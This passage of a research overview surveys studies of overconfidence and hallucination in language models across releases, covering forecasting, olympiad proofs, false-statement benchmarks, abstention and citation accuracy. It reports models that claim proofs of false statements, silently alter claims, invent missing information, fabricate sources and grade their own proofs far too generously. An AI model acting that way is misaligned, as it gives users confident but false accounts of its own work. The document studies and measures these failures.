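The figure for GPT-5.2 is almost certainly too high. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", even when the model's own answer was "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Nel's scoring therefore counted a confident, correct "no" as a large error. If the model in the ten-forecast example had reported its three 20% forecasts as 80% confidence in "no", its calibration error would have risen from 18 to 28 points, even though the forecasts were equivalent. DeepSeek-V3.2 often did the same as GPT-5.2, with 204 "no" answers and only 42 numbers below 50. Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, with 191 "no" answers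 and 177 numbers below 50.

Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids most of this problem, because Nel's average treats a 20% chance of "yes" as 80% confidence in "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 39.5 |

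GPT-5.2 is still the most overconfident of the three models, but by about 15 points rather than 40. When it stated more than 90% confidence, it was wrong 28% of the time. With 300 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap for Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

None of the models' answers warranted much confidence, because only 40% of the events happened and answering "no" every time would have been 60% accurate. The study is weak evidence for Nel's conclusion about reasoning, because it compared models from different companies and did not run GPT-5.2 with less reasoning.

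### Better forecasts, uncertain calibration

Larger forecasting projects have followed models for longer, and the models' scores have improved a great deal. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. Epoch AI explains that some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of, for example, economic statistics.

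The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The Institute adjusts these scores for difficulty because models released at different times face different questions. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were then still 0.017 ahead of the best models. By July 2026 the two were about level, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

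Critics dispute that result, mainly over the market questions. On those questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives Brier scores of roughly 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes a problem with using ForecastBench to measure calibration. Forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and a price of 30 cents on the dollar amounts to a 30% forecast. A model that copies the price also copies the market's calibration, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of the model's own judgement. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough settled market questions had scored worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it.

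In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them for comparison. The professionals still beat the best bots, but the gap had nearly closed, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

It is unclear whether the models themselves became better calibrated over this period, because bot makers can adjust a model's forecasts before submitting them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bot makers combine several forecasts, correct their calibration afterwards and cap extreme values. Any of these steps can remove overconfidence after the model has answered. For example, if a bot maker caps forecasts at 95%, a model's overconfident 99% is scored as 95%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also describes a system that uses statistical calibration to counter biases in the underlying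 models. These corrections suggest that the models' raw probabilities were not yet reliable.

Tournament rankings are also too noisy to show what a new release contributed. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot placed 37th of 551 in the site's summer 2025 Cup and 23rd of 539 in the autumn one, using Gemini 2.5 Pro both times.

### Olympiad proofs

In mathematics, researchers can compare what a model claims with what it has done. MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competitions and research problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MathArena team began testing models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Eleven models attempted each problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded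 the proofs, with two graders per problem and a maximum total score of 42 points.

The best model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, earned 30% of the points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25% and o3 with 22%. Seven models scored 5% or less, and only one of their 168 solutions, by Grok 3, earned full marks.

Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues noted two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at the second problem, in which it wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, and when they fail, it is most often because they found no solution. The models instead called essential steps trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held.

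A year later, the proofs were far better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports scores on the 2026 olympiad of 98% for GPT-5.5, 95% for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 lost so few points that it had little room to be overconfident. Opus 4.6 lost more than half the points, but the published scores do not include how often it admitted that a proof was incomplete.

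The grading experiments measure overconfidence indirectly. In both years the team gave some models a marking scheme and had each one mark the proofs, including its own.

| Model marking its own proofs | Olympiad | Experts' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2025 | 2% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 95% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 74% | 86% |
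| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 could not have overrated itself by more than five points, so its accurate self-rating is weak evidence of good judgement. Opus 4.6 could have overrated itself by much more, but did so by 12 points, compared with 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests better judgement, but the comparison is rough because the 2026 graders could also run code and read tidied versions of the proofs.

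In early 2026, models still confidently made things up when given research questions. One question, from a December 2025 paper, asked for an exact constant in graph theory. The answer is 3/7, but about 90% of the models' attempts gave 2/5. In more than half of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash attributed the wrong value to a 1988 proof by Speckenmeyer, who did work on graphs in the 1980s but did not prove this.

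### False statements offered for proof

A model that can solve most problems still needs to recognise one that has no solution. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions to make 501 plausible but false statements, and recorded how often a model offered a proof anyway.

| Model | Offered a proof of the false statement | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|
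| o4-mini | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70% | 49% |

The margins of error are about four points either way. GPT-5's advantage over o4-mini is clear and gives some independent support to OpenAI's claims about GPT-5, although o4-mini is a smaller model. GPT-5-mini wrote the false versions and graded the responses, which might favour OpenAI's models, but its grades matched human grades 95% of the time.

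The difference between the two Gemini models is within the margin of error, and most of it seems to come from problem-solving ability. On proof problems, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false version 32% of the time when it could solve the original and 55% when it could not. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 33% and 56%. Gemini 3 Pro could solve more of the problems, which lowered its overall rate. The two models had differed in the same way on AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly but was no more likely to decline to answer.

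MathArena's BrokenArXiv is harder, and the team keeps it current by building new sets from recent research papers. They take a result from a paper, alter it so that it contradicts the original, and tell the model to try to prove it. One true theorem concerned a puzzle in which pressing a light on a network also switches its neighbours. The false version replaced "matchings" with "perfect matchings", and a ring of four lights refutes it. Most models found that counterexample, but Opus 4.6 failed in three of its four attempts, once by "proving" the false claim and twice by correcting it without saying so.

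Scores from early and late 2026 are on different scales. At first, a model earned full credit either for rejecting the statement or for admitting that it had no proof, but later the admission earned only two thirds of full credit. The last column therefore gives the score of a model that always admits it has no proof.

| Model | Statements from | Score | Score for always admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
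| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | early 2026 | 14% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 16% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | 38% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | early 2026 | 72% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 27% | 67% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 28% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 51% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October build | September 2026 | 56% | 67% |
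| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 77% | 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 83% | 67% |

Of the 11 models tested on the September statements, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 did better than a model that always gave up. They also led the other main entrants on the August and October sets. When other models graded the same responses, most scores changed by no more than about two points.

GPT-6.1 Sol did well on the false statements. In 106 attempts, it rejected the statement in 55, admitted its proof was incomplete in 49 and claimed a proof in 2. Dekoninck and colleagues then gave it the true versions, to check that it was not simply declining to claim proofs in general. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts, admitted a gap in 34 and rejected the statement in 2. The two claimed proofs of false statements and the two rejections of true ones all concerned one question, where the model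 relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had refuted. The check covered only what the model claimed, so some of the 70 proofs may be flawed. GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proof in 168 responses, but its true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Going along with the request explains part of the poor scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14% on the March statements when told to prove them. When the researchers instead asked whether each statement was true or false, it correctly identified 61% of the false ones, so it could evidently have doubted many of the claims it "proved". But it accepted the other 39% even when free to reject them. Compliance therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the user gets a confident proof of a false statement either way.

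Low hallucination rates on factual questions did not carry over to proofs. On AA-Omniscience, Argon's rate was only 4% and Grok 4.7's was 20%. BrokenArXiv gives an honest response to a false statement at least two thirds of the credit, so their scores there imply that Argon failed to give one at least 23% of the time and Grok 4.7 at least 58%. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern, with the best early score on false statements but a hallucination rate of 86% on factual questions. One plausible reason is that a model can test a theorem by looking for a counterexample but cannot use reasoning to recover a date it never learned.

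### Comparing releases on the same fresh questions

Few studies test several generations of one developer's models on the same set of new questions, partly because questions that are new to one model may be in the training data of the next. KalshiBench's questions were a fair test of GPT-5.2, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the outcomes. To compare generations, a tester needs the old model to still be available and the new model's training data to predate the questions. Nel tested only one model from each company. The olympiad study included several from OpenAI, but o3 and o4-mini were released after the problems were public.

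The cleanest comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within about two months of each other and which were tested on the same BrokenArXiv statements. GPT-5.5 scored 31 points higher on the February set and 37 points higher on the March set, according to the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Because the improvement appears on two separate sets, it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of questions.

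Where the sets differ, only very large changes in score support a conclusion. Judging by their scores, Opus 4.6 earned no credit on at least 91% of its responses, and Opus 5.5 on at most 23%. Neither the new scale nor a different month's statements could plausibly explain so large a difference, so Anthropic's models almost certainly became less likely to offer proofs of false claims. Google's record is harder to interpret because Argon's score is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

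Forecasting has no comparable pair of results for the stated confidence of a model and its predecessor. A tester could produce one by giving both models the same open questions on the same day, without showing them market prices, and recording their uncorrected probabilities.

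## Experiments on difficulty, reasoning and the way confidence is asked for

Comparing two releases can show that overconfidence changed but rarely why, because a new model usually differs from the old one in size, training data and post-training. Some researchers have varied one condition at a time, such as the difficulty of the questions, the amount of reasoning, or when the model states its confidence. Calibration errors in this section are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, as in the forecasting studies, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for Humanity's Last Exam.

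### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered plan (one fixed in advance). The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

Five of the sets already existed and differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers wrote a sixth, LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty alone. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance for any guess can be calculated from US Social Security life tables.

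With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have long found this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The models' confidence responded too weakly to difficulty, rising by 46 points between the two margins while the true chance rose by 82.

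Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of each. It states 90% confidence when it judges a question easy and 10% when it judges it hard, but it misjudges a quarter of the questions of each kind. Its average confidence on the hard questions is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30%, which is 20 points too high. On the easy ones it is 70%, which is 20 points too low. Confidence and accuracy both average 50% over the whole test, so the model has no general bias, but it would look badly overconfident if tested only on hard questions.

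A more capable model can therefore look better calibrated on an unchanged test, because more of the questions are easy for it. If confidence follows a straight line between the two LifeEval averages, a model with 30% accuracy would state about 46% confidence, and a successor with 60% accuracy would state about 63%. Overconfidence would fall from about 16 points to about 3, even though confidence depends on difficulty in the same way for both models.

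The LifeEval line also helps interpret the results on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.4 Pro was 19 points more accurate than GPT-5, and the line would predict a rise of about 11 points in equivalent confidence. The actual rise was seven points, so it does not suggest worse judgement. From o3 to GPT-5, however, equivalent confidence rose by 21 points while accuracy rose by only five, which the hard-easy effect cannot explain.

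Related models can also be compared on the same questions in this study. The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Question set | GPT-4o → o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | +8 → −3 | +12 → +8 | +10 → +11 |
| Science, multiple choice | −5 → −15 | −5 → −5 | −11 → −4 |
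| Law-school logic puzzles | +50 → −15 | +39 → +26 | +29 → +4 |
| Reading comprehension | −14 → −22 | −14 → −16 | −22 → −7 |
| Judging a supplied answer | +24 → +2 | +8 → +44 | +15 → +9 |
| LifeEval | +5 → 0 | −1 → −4 | +10 → +3 |

On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15. Nearly all of that change came from accuracy rising from 36% to 97%, while stated confidence fell by only four points. o3 also stated lower confidence than GPT-4o on every other set, including the easy ones. This agrees with Scale's finding that o3 was underconfident on simple maths problems.

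Claude Sonnet 4 was much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at judging supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately false. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own. Sonnet 4's confidence in these answers averaged 96%, compared with 60% for 3.7 Sonnet. On trivia and logic, however, Sonnet 4 was slightly less overconfident than 3.7 Sonnet.

These comparisons have several limits. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after cleaning, and the researchers dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", although some of those may have been the most honest answers. The five reasoning models followed difficulty on LifeEval much more closely than the other six, but some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorisation in about 71% of the responses from R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect remained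 in the responses without such signs.

### More reasoning before the answer

If noise in a model's judgement causes much of the problem, more time to reason might reduce it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort, using five question sets. Its detailed results support a narrower claim than its conclusion that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

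Averaged over all five sets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. It helped calibration where it led to more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, more reasoning raised accuracy a little and calibration error by much more.

The clearest evidence that more reasoning effort harms calibration comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, this error rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a response more consistent with itself, which leads the model to state higher confidence whether or not the answer is right.

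Reasoning effort had no uniform effect in later studies, which asked models for numerical ranges that should contain the true value a given share of the time. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), more effort generally improved calibration but did little for GPT-5.1. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), effort level made a significant difference for four of nine models, and not always in the same direction. In that study, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time, at any effort level. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident, so reasoning can't be the underlying cause.

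Mei and colleagues also had a model review its own work. In a new session, they gave the model its earlier reasoning and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They used one neutral prompt and two that instructed the model to find flaws. One of those two left out the model's earlier confidence.

The two critical prompts improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. On one chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude answered wrongly, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75% or 80% when told to look for flaws. Claude raised its confidence from 90% to 95% after all three prompts and praised the reasoning it was supposed to criticise. Mei and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how Anthropic built Claude, which they could not examine.

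### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training a model to reason may have more effect than the length of its reasoning on how often it declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

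One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek's R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions but abstained 24% less on average when they should have declined to answer. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a firm answer.

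The open model Tülu 3 provided more direct evidence about the cause, because its developers had released copies from successive stages of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which trained the model on example answers and on preferences between answers. It fell after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that a model will guess if declining to answer earns no credit, although here the incentive came from training rather than from a public benchmark.

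More recent open models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Relative to their skill at answering, the reasoning versions were worse at declining underspecified questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They usually noticed that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

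Not all leading proprietary models follow this pattern. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. A model that can identify the correct answer should decline to answer more often once that option is gone.

| Model | Declined with the correct option present |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
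| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% |
| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |

Sol and Astra are both OpenAI reasoning models but decline to answer at different rates, so reasoning training alone does not determine how often a model declines. This difference also supports Artificial Analysis's finding, on a different kind of question, that guessing has fallen.

Removing the correct answer raised abstention surprisingly little, by 11.1 points for Astra, 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1 and less for the other six models, whose increases were not statistically significant. Sol therefore still chose a wrong option at least 89% of the time. Astra declined 63% of the questions when the correct answer was available and 74% when it was not, so most of its abstentions did not depend on whether the answer was there. Some of them may be justified, since a model that can't identify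 the answer is right to decline in either case. But Astra probably also declined questions it could have answered.

### Confidence before and after a task

People usually learn something about their ability by attempting a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tests, without telling them which answers were right. In one test they identified 20 hand-drawn sketches, and in another they answered 22 trivia questions with two options each.

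| Test and participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
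| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard it was to think of an answer, and that models lack this cue. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, lowered its estimate after the trivia test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its estimate, but this was a correction because it had underestimated itself. People overcorrected, and their final estimate was below the 11 they could expect to get right by tossing a coin.

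In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models but asked for confidence on each question instead of an estimate of the total score. Each model rated its chance of solving a problem before answering it, then rated its confidence in its answer afterward.

| Calibration error, before → after solving | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 19.5 → 19.4 | 7.1 → 7.7 |
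| Mathematics | 38.1 → 31.5 | 18.8 → 10.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 48.3 → 28.6 | 34.1 → 47.2 |

Solving the problem first usually helped or made little difference, but it made Sonnet 4.6 much worse calibrated on logic puzzles. Both models remained highly confident in answers they had made up. Calibration stayed about the same when Kale translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, but it was substantially worse on 201 new questions about unfamiliar events and public information from the region where Marathi is spoken.

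*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were less overconfident on two standard tests when researchers asked for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. Kale's results do not contradict this, because Kale asked for confidence separately from the answer both before and after the model solved the problem. Scale's rewording of its o3 prompt also had a large effect, so a comparison between releases is reliable only if testers keep the wording and order of the questions the same.

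### Training that rewards honest confidence

Prompts can reduce overconfidence, but developers can also change what training rewards. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction, then

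reward = y − (q − y)².

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward under the usual scheme is 0.3, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new one, the average is −0.27 if the model states 90% and 0.09, the highest possible, if it states 30%. In general, if an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating *p*.

This also removes an apparent loophole, in which a model avoids any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. That answer would score zero, and any answer with some chance of being right scores higher, so the model still gains by giving its best answer.

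Researchers have since refined the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that if a model nearly always states the same few confidence values, the reward has few alternatives to reinforce. Teaching the model to use a wider range of values before applying the reward improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training led a model to express low confidence in most of its wrong answers without making its reasoning less accurate. The paper's analysis suggests that the model already contained a usable signal of doubt and that training mainly taught the model to report that signal.

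Other methods train models to decline to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether information was missing. In models with four to eight billion parameters, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to decline and then explain what was missing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) taught a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer and tested it on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so that declining everything would not score well.

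### Explaining the changes between releases

Difficulty explains much of Google's and Anthropic's progress on Humanity's Last Exam, where their models' accuracy more than doubled while equivalent confidence hardly changed. But it cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than their predecessors, since their accuracy was almost the same.

Reasoning training that rewards only correct answers may encourage models to guess. OpenAI's early record fits this, since o3 guessed more often than GPT-4o on AA-Omniscience when it lacked the right answer. But GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 are also reasoning models, and all three guessed much less often than their predecessors. If reasoning training encourages guessing, something else in their training must have outweighed that effect.

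A reward for declining to answer is the most likely cause. It could produce a large change in a single release without much effect on accuracy, and the experiments on small models show that such training works. A weaker reward in the next release could undo the change. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-5 this way, but only for situations such as missing images and broken tools. The developers have not disclosed what they rewarded when they trained the four models whose guessing fell most sharply: Astra, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

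Human ratings may have the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer assured answers, training on their preferences could teach a model to overstate its confidence. This might explain some of the setbacks, such as the return of guessing in Grok 4.5, but nobody outside xAI can check. Researchers could test Tülu 3 at each stage of training, but they have only the finished versions of the leading proprietary models, so they can't separate the effects of rewards, human ratings and new data.

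## Tests that resemble ordinary use

Outsiders can test a finished model in conditions close to everyday use, with web search, long answers and follow-up questions, even though they cannot see how the developer trained it. OpenAI's and xAI's main claims of fewer errors apply to such conditions, whereas AA-Omniscience consists of short questions that models answer from memory.

### HalluHard: long answers with sources

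*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the sources a model cites support what it writes. It contains 950 opening questions about law, published research, medical guidelines and programming. One of the legal questions is whether a court should admit testimony about a mechanic's travel plans in an assault trial. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

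A judging system built on GPT-5-mini takes up to five factual claims from each answer, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or if the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper by Wei and colleagues and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but the test requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed. For programming, the judge looks at the whole answer. The answer fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or invents an option for a real one.

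Fan and colleagues call the share of failures a hallucination rate. This rate is higher than the share of false statements, because a true claim with the wrong source also fails. Making up a source is still overconfidence, since the model could have written that it had none.

The table gives the failure rates for the main models, all at their default reasoning effort.

| Model | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
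|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
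| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76.8% | 74.6% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did no better on law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

Search mostly stopped the models from citing the wrong source. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that can identify a paper and its general topic but can't read it then guesses the details.

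They also noticed that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, and they think this probably explains the difference between the two. If so, part of Opus 4.5's lead comes from choosing pages it could read. This is a sensible way to avoid unsupported claims, although a specialist might prefer an answer drawn from the papers.

### What HalluHard adds about new releases

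GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in all four subjects. Its average failure rate was 17% lower in relative terms with reasoning and 18% lower without it (58.8% against 71.8%). This independent result roughly agrees with OpenAI's own charts, which had shown major errors about a fifth lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5. The two are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI counted errors in answers to ChatGPT users' prompts, while Fan and colleagues counted unsupported claims on hard questions without search.

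Reasoning effort complicates the comparison somewhat. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Some reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.2, but its rate varied by up to 7.8 points between low, medium and high effort, with no clear trend. The 13-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on law is larger than that variation.

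The absolute failure rates on HalluHard are far higher than any OpenAI published. Without search, about 1% of GPT-5's claims were false on the LongFact questions, compared with a 65% failure rate on HalluHard. The gap is partly because HalluHard counts unsupported claims as failures, and partly because the two tests cover different subjects. LongFact covers well-documented topics, while Fan and colleagues wanted questions that would stay difficult as models improved, so they drew half of the research questions in HalluHard from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

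Follow-up questions showed that models repeat their own earlier errors, which single questions can't reveal. On the three subjects that required citations, failure rates tended to rise over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again in later ones. Once a model has invented a source, that source is part of the conversation, and the model treats it as established at the next turn. In programming, failure rates tended to fall, since those conversations started with a broad request and narrowed to fixing one function.

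Fan and colleagues also asked the models a separate set of 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. The training data may have included a little about an obscure painting, enough to lead a model to guess. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to decline less often with reasoning.

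The models declined far more often on these short questions than in the long answers. This is direct evidence that caution on short factual questions may not extend to the answers people usually request, which was the doubt about GPT-6 Astra's result on AA-Omniscience. Fan and colleagues tested models released before guessing dropped sharply in 2026, so the gap could have narrowed since.

HalluHard measures declining to answer only indirectly, through the share of claims that fail. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and six fail, a rate of 60%. If the next release admits ignorance instead of making three of the bad claims, its rate falls to three in seven, or 43%. If it instead keeps all six and adds ten safe, obvious claims with good sources, its rate falls to six in 20, or 30%. Fan and colleagues took a fixed number of claims from each answer so that long answers would not count for more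 than short ones, but they sampled the claims at random, so padding an answer still tends to lower its failure rate.

The judge is reasonably reliable. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with the consensus of two postgraduate annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively, on these two questions. Errors at this rate could shift a model's score by several points but would not produce the 30-point difference that search made for Opus 4.5.

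### False claims in the news

HalluHard's questions have answers in reliable sources, but a search about a recent news story may turn up a planted falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat such falsehoods. According to The Decoder, for example, its researchers checked in August 2025 whether chatbots would repeat a false story from the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

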